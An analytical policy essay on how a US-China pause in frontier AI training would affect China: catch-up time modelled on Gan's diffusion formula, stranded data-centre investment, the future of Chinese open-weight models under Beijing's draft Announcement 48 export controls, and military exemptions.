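Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, an economics paper from November, boils these routes down to two quantities. Diffusion, the knowledge a follower gets from the leader, closes a share δ of the remaining gap each month. The follower's own research closes a fixed amount, a, whatever the gap. If the leader halts with a gap of G, the gap shrinks at a rate of a + δG, and the follower catches up after

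(1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a) months.

Nobody has measured δ or a. Gan infers them from two figures proposed by the AI Futures Project: a lead of four to eight months, and a catch-up time of about 12 months if the leader stops. Suppose the lead is six months and the follower was keeping pace before the halt. If one unit of progress is what the leader achieved in a month before the halt, G is 6 and a + δG is 1. The formula then gives 12 months only if a is about 0.2 and δ about 0.13. On these values, about 80% of the follower's progress when the leader halts comes from diffusion and 20% from its own research.

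| Months since the halt | Remaining gap | Follower's monthly progress | Part from diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 1.00 | 80% |
| 3 | 3.5 | 0.67 | 70% |
| 6 | 1.9 | 0.45 | 55% |
| 9 | 0.7 | 0.30 | 33% |
| 12 | 0 | 0.20 | 0% |

The last stretch is the slowest because there is less left to copy as the gap closes. The follower makes up 2.5 months of the gap in the first three months and only 0.7 in the last three. By the end it is relying on its own research alone and moving at a fifth of its original speed. A common ceiling a little below the best American model would let Chinese developers avoid much of this slow stretch. If the ceiling were two months short of the American level, as in the earlier example with a ceiling at 28, they would reach it in under six months.

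The same equation applies if the leader slows down without stopping, which is closer to what Amodei wants. If American companies moved at half speed, the gap would shrink towards 2.2 months of progress at the old speed and stay there. Chinese developers would overtake them only if American companies moved more slowly than the pace of China's own research, which here is a fifth of the old American speed.

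These results depend heavily on the assumed catch-up time of 12 months. If that is right, a four-month lead implies that 94% of the follower's progress comes from diffusion, an eight-month lead implies 58%, and a seven-month lead, the average for Chinese models, implies about 70%. If the lead is instead fixed at six months, a follower that copied nothing would catch up in six months, one that owed half its progress to diffusion in a little over eight, and one that owed 90% to it in about fifteen. The more Chinese developers depend on American ones, the longer they would need to catch up once American progress stopped. ChinaTalk's estimate that they would be about twice as far behind without drafting suggests heavy dependence, but it can't be converted into a share of monthly progress.

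Gan also assumes that Chinese developers would close the last of the gap slowly. If each American advance instead took a fixed six months to copy, Chinese developers would trail by six months while the Americans kept advancing, but they would match the last American model six months after it appeared. A steady lag fits both accounts equally well. Epoch AI's range of four to 14 months for the lag is evidence against a fixed delay, but it does not show that diffusion works as Gan describes.

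### Compute and the 4.4-month case

The paper's main calibration drops the constant speeds. It covers a future period from when AI can do the engineering in machine-learning research to when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Compute doubles every six months, which doubles research capacity every year, and better models make research more productive. Gan fits this version to the same six-month lag and 12-month catch-up. In the fitted model, diffusion closes 10.6% of the gap each month and accounts for 81% of the follower's initial progress.

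A follower six months behind the leader but with equal compute would catch up in 4.4 months, because it would repeat the leader's last six months of work with more chips than the leader had at the time. Gan assumes no diffusion in this case, and copying could only shorten the time. By the same formula, a follower without diffusion would need six months with half the leader's compute, eight with a quarter and about 13 with a sixteenth. The Institute for Progress thinks Chinese labs have roughly a sixteenth.

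The follower in the paper's main calibration is much weaker than one with a sixteenth, or about 6%, of the leader's compute. Its own research is worth what 1.7% of the leader's compute would produce. Rerunning the equations with a sixteenth, and leaving diffusion unchanged, cuts the catch-up time from 12 months to about nine. The paper's leader and follower are generic, and its inputs are assumptions about a scenario rather than estimates of China and the United States, so the mismatch is not an error, but the 12-month figure is not a forecast for China.

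The follower's research in the simulation is also on a fixed path. In practice, if the Chinese government saw a chance to catch up within a year, it might move chips from serving customers to training and catch up sooner. The November rule might instead leave developers with too few chips in one place for the training runs they needed.

In the main calibration, chip restrictions have little effect on the time a follower needs to reach the frozen frontier, because most of its progress comes from diffusion. Cutting the speed of its own research by a quarter adds 1.5 months, and halving the growth of its research capacity adds 1.3 months. If Chinese developers do more of their own research than the calibration assumes, chip restrictions would delay them more, but the developers would also have started from a stronger position. American negotiators would therefore be taking a considerable risk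 if they relied on chip controls to protect their lead under a common ceiling.

If both countries obey a standstill, the gap between them doesn't close. The time a follower would need to catch up still falls, because compute accumulates while the models stay the same. A follower that started catching up after one year of standstill would need 8.6 months, and one that started after two years would need 5.7. Gan is interested in this mainly because faster catch-up leaves less time to respond to cheating. It would also matter if a common ceiling later replaced the standstill, since Chinese developers could then reach the old American level in about half the time.

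### If American companies stop publishing or serving models

During a halt, American companies would have no new frontier models to publish or serve, but they could still slow Chinese developers' catch-up by restricting access to their existing models and methods. In the main calibration, halving diffusion lengthens the catch-up from 12 months to 14.9. Ending diffusion completely on the day of the halt would lengthen it to about 20 months, according to the formula for a follower without diffusion. The catch-up would take about 13 months if the follower's own research were worth a sixteenth of the leader's compute.

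American companies could not abruptly stop their advances from spreading to Chinese developers. Published papers would remain available, and researchers could still change jobs. A developer that had already collected 100 billion tokens from Claude could keep training on them after Anthropic closed its account. American companies also earn their money by selling access to their models, which a training-only pause would still allow. If they withdrew their best models to stop distillation, they would lose customers to Alibaba and Moonshot.

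A cheaper approach is to keep serving a model but block the outputs that matter most. Hacking may be an example. AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 against the leading American models, after turning off the safeguards that normally stop the American models from helping attackers. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the American models averaged 76.2% on a test of exploiting flaws in the Chrome browser, compared with 32.2% for Kimi K3. The American models gained full control of the target in 20 of 41 tasks, and Kimi K3 in none. On a simulated company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the American models.

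Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3. The Decoder suggests that this could explain why Kimi K3 does well on general tests and badly at hacking, because Anthropic's filters would have kept most attack techniques out of the data Moonshot collected. If so, Chinese developers would find it hardest to catch up in the abilities that American companies never let the public use. The evidence for this is thin, because the accusation is unproven and Moonshot may simply have put less work into hacking. AISI had also found GLM-5.2 only four to seven months behind in hacking, about the same as the lag on general tests, which is hard to explain if blocked outputs were holding Chinese models back.

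American companies might also have unreleased models stronger than their public ones when the pause began. ChinaTalk estimates that these add about two months to the American lead. At the constant speeds used earlier, a lead of eight months instead of six would take nearly 14 months to close. It would probably take longer, because Chinese developers can't distil a model they can't access. If the ceiling were set at the level of the best public model, Chinese developers wouldn't need to match the unreleased ones to reach it, and any unreleased American models stronger than that would already be over the limit.

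### Drawing level and staying level

Even if Chinese models caught up during a pause, China would still be at a disadvantage when it ended. In one run of the main calibration, the leader halts for 36 months while the follower keeps going. The follower passes the frozen frontier, but the leader restarts with three years of extra chips and reaches the final milestone first, less than four months after restarting. Once the follower is ahead, it has nobody to copy and must rely on its own research, which runs at 13% of the leader's speed.

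Chinese developers might do better than the simulated follower, because they probably have a larger share of compute. But Epoch AI doubts that better methods and distillation can fully make up for a tenfold shortage of compute. If that shortage lasted, China would benefit from catching up mostly during the pause, when its companies could sell models as good as any American one and American companies could not release better ones.

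## What would happen to China's data centres and compute spending

A training halt would leave Chinese companies with chips, networks and buildings bought for training runs they could no longer carry out. An asset is stranded if a change in law, technology or demand destroys most of its value long before it wears out. A server that is idle for three months until a new customer rents it isn't stranded, though it loses some value as it ages. A pause also wouldn't strand a data centre that was already empty, or money that companies had not yet spent.

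### Who is spending, and how much

Large Chinese companies will spend 932 billion yuan ($139 billion) on AI infrastructure in 2026, about twice as much as in 2025, according to a September forecast in Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing*. After their first-quarter results, the four largest American spenders, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, had plans to spend about $725 billion in total, by Tom's Hardware's count. That is more than five times as much, though some of it is not for AI.

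The latest quarterly figures for Alibaba and Tencent come from City News Service's *As the Cost of Building AI Soars*, and China Mobile's plan comes from Yicai Global's *China’s Big Three Telcos Shift Spending Focus to Computing Power*. Trivium China (2026) traces the 2 trillion yuan figure for the state's data-centre plan to January 2025, when officials projected that much investment over five years. The rows below overlap because some of the state's total is money that companies would spend anyway.

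| Spender | Period | Capital spending (billion yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | July to September 2026 | 50.5 |
| Tencent | July to September 2026 | 81.4 |
| China Mobile, including phone networks | 2026 plan | 136.6 |
| State data-centre plan | Yearly average | 400 |
| Chinese AI infrastructure | 2026 forecast | 932 |
| Four largest American spenders | 2026 plan | About 4,900 |

ByteDance is privately owned and doesn't publish accounts. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026), a SemiAnalysis study of more than 1,000 sites, estimates that ByteDance occupies about a fifth of China's 24 gigawatts of data-centre capacity and rents nearly all of that share. The state-owned telecom operators own a third of the total.

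Spending in 2027 may fall below Rhodium Group's forecast of more than 1.2 trillion yuan, which predates the November chip rule. Tencent now expects to spend less in 2027 than in 2026, and Alibaba says it may lower its long-term target of 20 gigawatts, according to AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026), a Reuters report.

### Idle data centres and scarce chips

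Beijing launched its "East Data, West Computing" programme in early 2022. Data centres in the west, where land and electricity are cheap, would do work that could wait, while those near the eastern cities would handle work that needed a quick response. Local officials built far more capacity than users needed. Some western centres used only 20–30% of their capacity, against an official goal of more than 60%, according to *Abundant electricity isn’t enough*, an article from the Australian think tank ASPI. TechSpot reported in 2025 that a new centre in Zhengzhou gave away computing vouchers and still struggled to find users.

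That glut is the closest precedent for a training halt. Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer* describes many smaller Chinese companies giving up pretraining and instead adapting existing models, usually DeepSeek's. Investors had designed many of the new centres for large training runs. The monthly rent for a server with eight H100s fell 58%, from 180,000 yuan to 75,000. Introl sells data-centre services and relies partly on local media, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

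By September 2026 the market had turned. The same kind of server rented for up to 87,000 yuan in the Yangtze River Delta, and a customer offering 100,000 for a three-month rental couldn't find one, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 in the Yangtze River Delta breaks 87,000*. Rents usually fall as chips age, so even a modest rise for a chip from 2022 suggests a shortage. The *Economic Daily*, a state newspaper, reported that cloud companies including Tencent and Alibaba raised some prices by more than 30% this year. In Hong Kong, Chinese demand, much of it for inference, pushed wholesale data-centre prices up by 90%, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI boom sends Hong Kong data centre prices soaring* (2026).

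Some sites are still empty. At a Shanghai conference in November, a telecoms executive said there was both a surplus and a shortage of computing power. Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say* attributes this to mismatches between chip models, regions and times of day. VNET, a large data-centre landlord, has 330 megawatts that nobody is using yet, according to *GDS Q3 2026* (Sean, 2026). The national vacancy rate is therefore a poor guide to whether a cluster of good chips would be put to new use.

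### What could switch to inference

Most of a training cluster, including the chips, power supply and cooling, could be used to serve customers, but the network is more specialised. Thousands of chips exchange results constantly during a training run, so developers pay for very fast links across the whole building. A chip answering users' questions mostly needs fast links to the few dozen or few hundred chips running the same copy of the model, so the rest of the network would go mostly unused.

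Remote sites are harder to judge. Distance alone shouldn't stop a data centre in Inner Mongolia from serving chatbots or coding agents in Shanghai. ASPI points out that inference needs quick replies, but light in a fibre travels 2,000 kilometres and back in about 20 milliseconds, and a chatbot takes seconds to write an answer. ASPI also notes that some western regions lack the fibre to move large amounts of data, so using remote sites this way would depend on somebody paying for enough of it.

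Rents partly support this. In October, an H100 server in the north-west was listed at 87,000 yuan a month, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *A100 monthly rental prices catch up on October 9* (2026), the same as the highest rent in the Yangtze River Delta a few weeks earlier. But these are asking prices, and customers may want remote servers for training. If so, a halt would remove the demand that supports these rents.

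Observers also disagree about whether Beijing still wants data centres in western China. ChinaTalk's *"Eastern Data, Western Compute" is Fake* argues that Beijing is backtracking. The Carnegie Endowment thinks it wants to keep steering them there, partly to use surplus wind and solar power. Training suits that purpose because it doesn't have to be near users. If training halted, planners would need another use for the electricity.

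Developers with long leases would still owe rent during a pause. In October, 64 servers with H200 chips in the north-west were on offer under a five-year contract at 132,000 yuan a month each. A developer that rented them all would owe about 507 million yuan over the five years. That money would go to the lessor, so if both companies are Chinese, the lease determines which of them bears the loss. China as a whole would lose only if the servers stood idle.

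### An estimate of the loss

Let F be what China's AI data centres cost to build and equip, t the share of them used for frontier training, u the part of that share's value that nobody can reuse, and d the part of the remaining fleet that loses its customers because of the halt. The stranded value is

F × [t × u + (1 − t) × d].

Rhodium Group's growth rates imply that Chinese companies spent about 345 billion yuan in 2024 and 460 billion in 2025. Adding this year's 932 billion gives an F of about 1.7 trillion yuan. Another method gives a similar answer. A campus in Inner Mongolia that Epoch AI tracks cost an estimated $8.4 billion and holds the equivalent of 123,000 H100s, which works out to about $68,000 per H100-equivalent. The Institute for Progress's figures imply that China has about 3.6 million H100-equivalents at home, which at that price would have cost $246 billion, or 1.65 trillion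 yuan. The close match is partly luck, since smuggled chips cost more and some of the spending went on equipment that hasn't arrived.

No published figure exists for t. Suppose it is 30%, which is twice the 15% that would be left for all training if inference takes 85% of Chinese compute, as forecast. For u, suppose that of every 100 yuan spent on a training cluster, 72 go on servers, 8 on the network and 20 on buildings and power. The network figure has some basis in Chinese lending records described in Reuters' *Alice Huang-linked firms listed $270 million in AI servers in China*, where networking equipment made up about a tenth of the hardware's value.

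- **Servers lose 5%.** Moving 30% of the fleet to inference would raise inference capacity by 43%, which demand growing at 42% a year would absorb in about a year. The average server would stand idle for six months, or a tenth of a five-year life, and customers already waiting for chips might halve that.
- **The network loses half its value.**
- **Buildings and power lose a fifth**, mostly at remote sites.

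Together these come to 11.6 yuan in every 100, so u is about 12%. If the rest of the fleet keeps its customers, the halt strands 1.7 trillion × 30% × 12%, or about 61 billion yuan ($9 billion), which is less than Tencent spent in a single quarter.

| Case | t | u | d | Stranded value (billion yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference so short of chips that only the network loses value | 30% | 4% | 0% | 20 |
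| Starting assumptions | 30% | 12% | 0% | 61 |
| Buildings at half the training sites become worthless | 30% | 18% | 0% | 92 |
| A tenth of other capacity loses its customers | 30% | 12% | 10% | 180 |
| Large training share, bad sites and weak demand | 50% | 18% | 20% | 323 |

The fourth row shows that demand matters more than conversion. If only a tenth of the inference fleet lost its customers, it would cost about 119 billion yuan, nearly twice the loss on the training clusters. That could happen if companies stopped buying AI services because the models had stopped improving.

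Chinese companies currently have too few chips to meet demand. Alibaba's AI cloud business grew by 53% last quarter, but its chief executive says growth may slow to 30–45% until the company's own chips arrive, according to *Alibaba Cloud* (Sean, 2026). While customers are waiting for capacity, weaker demand would first shorten the queue. The first two rows therefore seem most likely for a halt that began in 2027. The later rows would become more plausible if chip supply caught up with demand before the halt began.

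All five rows use the equipment's original cost, so they overstate the loss on older servers. They also leave out what companies would save. If 30% of the 1.2 trillion yuan of spending forecast for 2027 was for frontier training, a halt would free 360 billion yuan, about six times the stranded value in the second row. Companies could spend that money on inference or keep it. American companies have invested far more in their data centres, so if the same shares applied, their stranded value would be at least five times that of Chinese companies.

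### Rented compute in South-East Asia

None of this includes the data centres that Chinese companies rent abroad. At the Inner Mongolian campus's price, the roughly one million H100-equivalents they rent would have cost about $68 billion, more than seven times the $9 billion estimate for a halt. Those sites could lose their Chinese tenants under the November rule even without a pause.

Much of that loss would fall outside China, because the landlords usually own the buildings and often the chips. Malaysia has recorded 385.7 billion ringgit of investment related to data centres since 2021, and Thailand about $22.6 billion, according to IBTimes UK. Banks have also started lending against the chips. *Banks chase risky chip loans* (Chuang and Liu) counts roughly $3.8 billion of recent loans in which banks played a key role, including $3.1 billion to a single operator in Indonesia. Other customers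 could take over many of the chips, since the rule only restricts who may use them.

Chinese tenants would lose any deposits and prepayments, but their biggest loss would be the compute. A pause would add to their losses only where Washington had granted licences, and even then they could keep using the chips for inference.

### Who in China would pay

Alibaba and Tencent own many of the best chips and could put them to use quickly. A halt might ease the strain on their finances. In the third quarter, Alibaba's cash flow after investment was minus 34.5 billion yuan and Tencent's was minus 69 billion. Caixin Global's *Chinese cloud firms' AI spending to trail US peers* (2026) reports that Moody's still counts their large cash reserves as a strength. The two companies would lose some business from start-ups that rent their chips for training, but other cloud customers are waiting.

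Investors in those start-ups have less protection. Zhipu, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot raised 179 billion yuan in the first eight months of 2026, compared with about 9 billion in private funding in all of 2025, according to World Journal's *中衝刺AI基建 今年資本支出倍增至9320億 仍比不上美國*. Those investors were paying largely for the prospect of better models. Their losses could easily exceed 61 billion yuan, but the table leaves them out because they come from falling share prices, not from a fall in the value of equipment. Some of the loss has already happened, as shares in MiniMax and Zhipu have fallen to about a tenth of their peak.

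Lenders are at risk if server rents fall. An H100 server costs about 3.2 million yuan, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *Indexes Edge Up for Two Cards; H200 Rental at 98,000*. At September's average rent of 82,500 yuan a month, it pays for itself in a little over three years, before electricity and other costs. If rents fell by 58%, as they did in the last glut, it would need more than seven and a half years, longer than it is likely to be worth running. Chinese AI companies rely heavily on bank loans, and some rental businesses have pledged their servers as security. Reuters found one deal in which a branch of the state-backed aviation group AVIC financed 128 servers worth $57 million.

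A halt would probably hurt builders early. Sean calculates that GDS, another large landlord, will build about 12 billion yuan of data centres this year but pay only 8.5 billion, so its suppliers are waiting for the rest. If ByteDance stopped ordering new halls, some suppliers could wait much longer for their money.

The worst losses might fall on data centres that never trained a frontier model. Once Alibaba moved its Nvidia chips to inference, those chips would compete with weaker ones for the same customers. In September a server with Huawei's older Ascend 910B chips rented for 15,000 to 20,000 yuan a month, about a fifth of the rent for an H100 server, and its owner would have to charge less or leave it idle. State-backed centres are especially exposed, because the national plan requires at least 80% domestic technology. The owners would already have paid Huawei for their chips, so Huawei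 would lose money only if they ordered fewer new ones.

Local governments would be least able to absorb the loss. Guizhou is heavily indebted and has made no profit from its data-centre expansion despite large subsidies, according to ASPI. Xi has publicly asked whether every province needs to develop AI and computing power, so indebted provinces can't count on a rescue. The newer national network would put more of the risk on Beijing, which plans to fund it mainly through government bonds and state investment funds, according to The Edge Singapore.

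## What a pause would do to China's open-weight models

A company that is short of chips can still reach customers abroad by publishing its model and letting them run it on their own hardware. Most Chinese developers do this, publishing the model's weights (its parameters) but usually not the training data or training code. A pause could make these free models more valuable by stopping the paid ones from improving, but it could also forbid developers from publishing any more.

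### Why Chinese companies give models away

According to ChinaTalk, openness won Chinese companies trust and a worldwide following, at some cost in revenue. A German engineering company may not want to send its designs to a server in Hangzhou, but it can download Alibaba's Qwen and run it in its own building. Chinese developers also save the chips they would have needed to serve such customers. These savings have mattered more since the November rule, which makes it harder for the developers to rent data centres near their foreign users.

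The state has its own reasons to encourage this. Jin and colleagues reviewed Chinese policy documents and found that officials link openness to a larger developer community, technical standards and less dependence on foreign technology. Xi Jinping called for open-source development at July's AI conference in Shanghai. Influence over standards would come mostly from habit, since developers who have built their software around Qwen have a reason to want later models to work the same way. There is little evidence yet of how much influence China has gained this way.

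Openness also appeals to governments that worry about being cut off. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) argues that holding a model's weights gives a government control that renting access does not, because the supplier cannot withdraw the model. American policy has strengthened this argument. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) reports that the US Commerce Department told Anthropic in June 2026 to restrict access to its Fable 5 model. An Indian bank that had built its services on Qwen would not have to worry about such an order from Washington, and Beijing could not take away the copy the bank had already downloaded.

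### How far the models have spread

Chinese models' share of tokens on OpenRouter rose from under 2% in late 2024 to about 46% in June 2026, according to Awesome Agents' *China Weighs Copying US-Style AI Model Controls* (2026). By early September their share was about half. OpenRouter is only part of the market, though, and its figures exclude anyone who runs a downloaded model privately, which open weights make possible.

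Counts of derivative models are mixed. Jin and colleagues traced models on a public leaderboard to the official releases from which developers had adapted them. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B had 207 descendants, and a similar-sized Llama model from the American company Meta had 55. But in the next size up, Llama had 287 and Qwen had 33. The leaderboard data end in March 2025, so they miss the growth that followed DeepSeek's R1.

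Adopters of China's open-weight models include Airbnb, whose chief executive said in October 2025 that the company relied heavily on Qwen for customer service. A month later AI Singapore, a government programme, released a South-East Asian language model built on Qwen. Z.ai sells its models through Amazon's cloud, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). The security company CrowdStrike said in October that hackers had used DeepSeek's model to attack organisations in 14 countries, as Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*.

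Jin and colleagues found that researchers in China and the United States mention Chinese open models in their papers at similar rates, but American patents hardly mention Qwen or DeepSeek. They suspect that company lawyers prefer not to name Chinese models. Timing may also explain some of the difference, because the American patent office normally publishes an application 18 months after filing, and DeepSeek became famous only in January 2025.

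### Did American controls cause the shift?

Jin and colleagues have made the most direct attempt to connect China's open models to American containment. They counted forks, copies that developers make of a software project on GitHub, in the weeks around four American policy events. Three were rounds of chip controls, in October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024, and the fourth was the CHIPS Act of August 2022, which subsidised American chip-making. They compared projects related to language models with other projects, and Chinese activity with American activity.

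After these events, weekly forks per language-model project rose by 0.143 in the Chinese group and by 0.012 in the American one. The difference of 0.131 is about one extra fork per project every eight weeks. Jin and colleagues take this as a sign that restrictions pushed Chinese developers towards models they could run and adapt themselves.

The result is weaker than it looks, because Jin and colleagues did not know where the developers were. They inferred location from the time of day, counting every fork made before 18:00 as Chinese and every later one as American. GitHub's public records use universal time. If the study did too, someone who copied a project at noon in New York, or at any point in a London working day, counted as Chinese. Other events also fell within the study's windows of about five weeks. DeepSeek released V3 on 26 December 2024, less than four weeks after that month's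 controls, and many developers would have wanted a copy even without the controls.

The study is decent evidence that interest in open models grew during the years of containment, but weak evidence that containment caused the growth. Chinese policy already favoured open source before the controls began. If interest grew mostly for other reasons, it would probably last through a pause that relaxed the controls.

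### Free models at a frozen frontier

American companies can charge for their best models because nobody gives away anything as good. Grogan thinks this advantage is already gone. His main example is DeepSeek's R1, which he says matched OpenAI's o1 at a reported training cost of under $6 million. He contrasts this with Amodei's prediction that the frontier models of 2025 and 2026 would cost $5–10 billion. But he is comparing the cost of catching up with an existing model to the cost of building a future one, and the R1 figure leaves out the cost of most of the experiments behind it. The best open-weight models were also still several months behind the best closed ones this autumn.

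A pause could nevertheless bring about the situation Grogan describes. Under a common ceiling at the American level, Chinese developers would keep improving their models until they matched the best American ones, and could then publish them. American companies would have to compete with a free product of the same quality and couldn't release anything better. Under a standstill, the free models would stay a few months behind for as long as the agreement held. American companies would then keep the customers who needed the best model, but might still lose those who had been paying for it without needing it.

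Running a model with free weights still costs money, though. A model with 2 trillion parameters takes up 2 terabytes if each parameter is stored in eight bits. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a customer would need at least 25 of them to hold one copy, or 13 at four bits. Most customers would rather pay a cloud company to run the model, and many of the cloud companies with spare chips are American. They would have even more spare chips during a training halt.

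Chinese developers would therefore gain only part of what American developers lost. Suppose, hypothetically, that American companies sell $100 billion of access to their models a year and spend $60 billion running them. If equally good free models forced prices down to cost, customers around the world would save $40 billion a year. Alibaba and Moonshot would earn money only from customers who paid them for hosting or support. Beijing might still be pleased, because that $40 billion would otherwise have helped American companies prepare for the end of the pause.

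### Published weights as a leak

Nobody can take back published weights, which makes a pause harder to enforce. A developer that finds a dangerous ability in a hosted model can block it for every user the same day, but if people have downloaded the model, the developer can only warn them. Those users can also remove the model's safeguards, and some may live in countries that never signed the pause agreement.

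The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would limit further training of an existing model to 10^23 FLOP and require members to register groups of chips more powerful than 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s running at 40% of peak speed would take about six months to reach that training limit, so a group of chips small enough to go unregistered could not easily turn a published model into a much stronger one. But the same 16 chips could hold a four-bit copy of a 2-trillion-parameter model and run it without inspectors knowing. Negotiators could therefore tolerate open weights if they mainly feared stronger models, but would probably want to stop publication if they feared what today's models can already do.

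A ban on publishing model weights would harm China much more under a common ceiling than under a standstill. A standstill would leave China with no stronger models to publish, and its existing ones would already be on thousands of servers. Under a common ceiling, Chinese developers could spend a year catching up and then have to sell the result as a hosted service, the business in which their chip shortage hurts most and foreign customers have the most reason to distrust them.

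A pause would also hurt companies within China, because many smaller ones have given up training their own models and adapt DeepSeek's instead. Negotiators could let Alibaba share its weights privately with customers such as a factory in Suzhou, but each additional copy would make a leak more likely.

It is harder to say whether Chinese models would lose their following without new releases. Jin and colleagues found that Chinese and American developers copied new models equally fast at first, but that American interest levelled off sooner. This finding relies on the same time-of-day method. Developers normally drift away because something better comes out, and during a pause nothing much better would. Existing models could also keep improving a little through adaptation. On the same leaderboard, the best adapted versions repeatedly equalled or beat the official releases, though their advantage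 was smaller among the larger models.

A bigger threat to China's following would come from free American models. In March, Nvidia started a coalition with Mistral, Perplexity and other developers to build open frontier models. If a pause set a common ceiling but still allowed publication, the coalition could catch up with Alibaba and Moonshot. A government in Europe or India could then use an equally good free model with no Chinese connection, and Chinese developers would lose much of what now sets them apart. A ban on publishing would protect them if it took effect before the coalition caught up, because the best free models in circulation would still be Chinese.

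### Announcement 48

Beijing may restrict China's open models even without a pause. In July, Reuters reported that the Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on foreign access to their best models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). The talks covered both open and closed models. Under one option described by Awesome Agents, basic open models would need only a filing, advanced ones would need a security review, and the most sensitive might be barred from release or kept inside China.

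The ministry's public proposal in October was milder. Announcement 48, which it issued jointly with the science ministry on 16 October 2026, would add 40 technologies to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports, 23 of them in AI. Exporters would need a licence for the core technology of any model that met one of three tests:

- its training used at least 10^26 FLOP;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
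- it ranks in the global top ten.

Core technology includes the weights, source code, architecture and methods for speeding up training or inference. No released Chinese model was thought to have met the first test when ChinaTalk examined the draft, but four met the second, including Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max. More will soon meet it, since Alibaba said in September that it planned models of 5 to 10 trillion parameters. The third test could cover almost any successful model, because it counts rankings for performance, safety, training efficiency and the number of calls users make, and the ministry did not say whose rankings it would use.

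Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) and a briefing by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), set out how the draft would treat different ways of getting a restricted model to foreign users:

| How foreign users get the model | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Through an app, website or API (a connection for other software), with the model running in China | Outside the controls |
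| As a lightweight version on their own device | Outside the controls |
| From a data centre abroad that the Chinese developer runs itself | An export, but an automatic licence may be available |
| By receiving the weights under a commercial contract | An export that needs a licence |
| By downloading weights that are already public | Outside the controls |
| From a new open release | Automatic licence promised, details unsettled |

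The last two rows are hard to reconcile. The controls do not cover a model once it is public, but making it public may itself be an export. Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* quotes the ministry's promise that automatic licensing would let open-source exports proceed once the developer registered. Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute told the South China Morning Post it was unclear what this would mean in practice. He also thought the new requirements could delay or prevent deals between Chinese developers and foreign cloud companies.

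The draft isn't final. The ministry stopped taking comments on 15 November, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), dated 3 December, still treats the catalogue changes as a proposal. But one part already applies. Since 16 October, companies have had to register exports of any listed technology before making them, and also register exports that were already under way. Registration covers letting someone abroad use Chinese technology, which an open licence does. The form also has a question about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open releases. The promised automatic licences will have no legal force until the final rules appear.

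### Would Beijing close its models anyway?

If Beijing was going to stop companies from publishing their strongest models, China would lose little more from a pause that forbade publication. The draft offers some support for this, since it would prohibit exports of AI that writes malicious code capable of attacking critical infrastructure. The ministry justified the controls by the need to keep AI under human control and out of the hands of malicious groups, and negotiators of a pause would give the same reasons for restricting weights. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment said in July that China would have to face the fact that some models will eventually become dangerous, according to The News International's *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models*.

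Companies have become more careful since the draft came out. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent removed some hacking abilities from its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, and Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba announced its newest flagship Qwen without publishing the weights, but the draft may have had little to do with that, since Alibaba had kept earlier flagships closed, presumably for commercial reasons.

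The draft also shows that Beijing wants to keep much of what it gains from openness. The ministry could have required a full review of every open release, but instead it promised to clear them on registration. Companies may have influenced this choice. TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* reports that people in the industry had warned regulators that tighter controls would limit foreign adoption of Chinese AI.

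Some of Beijing's motives for controlling AI exports have nothing to do with dangerous models. Analysts quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* emphasise preventing the outflow of core technology. ChinaTalk points out that China's export-control catalogue has recently served as a list of technologies that Beijing can use as leverage because other countries depend on them. In 2020 officials added algorithms to it after Trump threatened to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold the American business. To use the controls as leverage, Beijing needs to be able to grant licences as well as refuse them, and a ban written into a treaty would take away that choice. Without such a ban, it could approve a release that helped Chinese companies win customers in Indonesia, then hold back the next one during a dispute with Washington.

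The draft should therefore lower an estimate of what China would lose from a publication ban, but only by the chance that Beijing would have withheld the same models itself. That chance may already be high for a model that is very good at hacking, but it looks low for a strong general model with its hacking abilities removed. Xiaojian Li, who founded the AI safety company Fangcun AI, calls removing such abilities a good compromise between cost and effectiveness, but says that no method eliminates the risk. Chinese negotiators could propose removal as a condition for publishing during a pause, and the Americans would want to know how easily someone could restore the abilities.

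The first large open release after the final catalogue appears will show Beijing's intentions better than the draft does. If Moonshot files its form and publishes a model of 3 trillion parameters the same week, Beijing still wants foreigners to have China's best models, and a pause that forbade such releases would deprive it of something it values. If the ministry holds the form for months, Beijing will have begun to give up much of that benefit without a pause.

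## Military exemptions and the fear of secret American development

A government that keeps a powerful model from the public can still give it to its armed forces. Anyone drafting a pause would have to decide whether its limits bind defence ministries and intelligence agencies as well as companies. If they bound only companies, Alibaba and Google would both have to stop, but the Pentagon could pay Google to carry on. China might refuse to sign for that reason, even if it liked the other terms.

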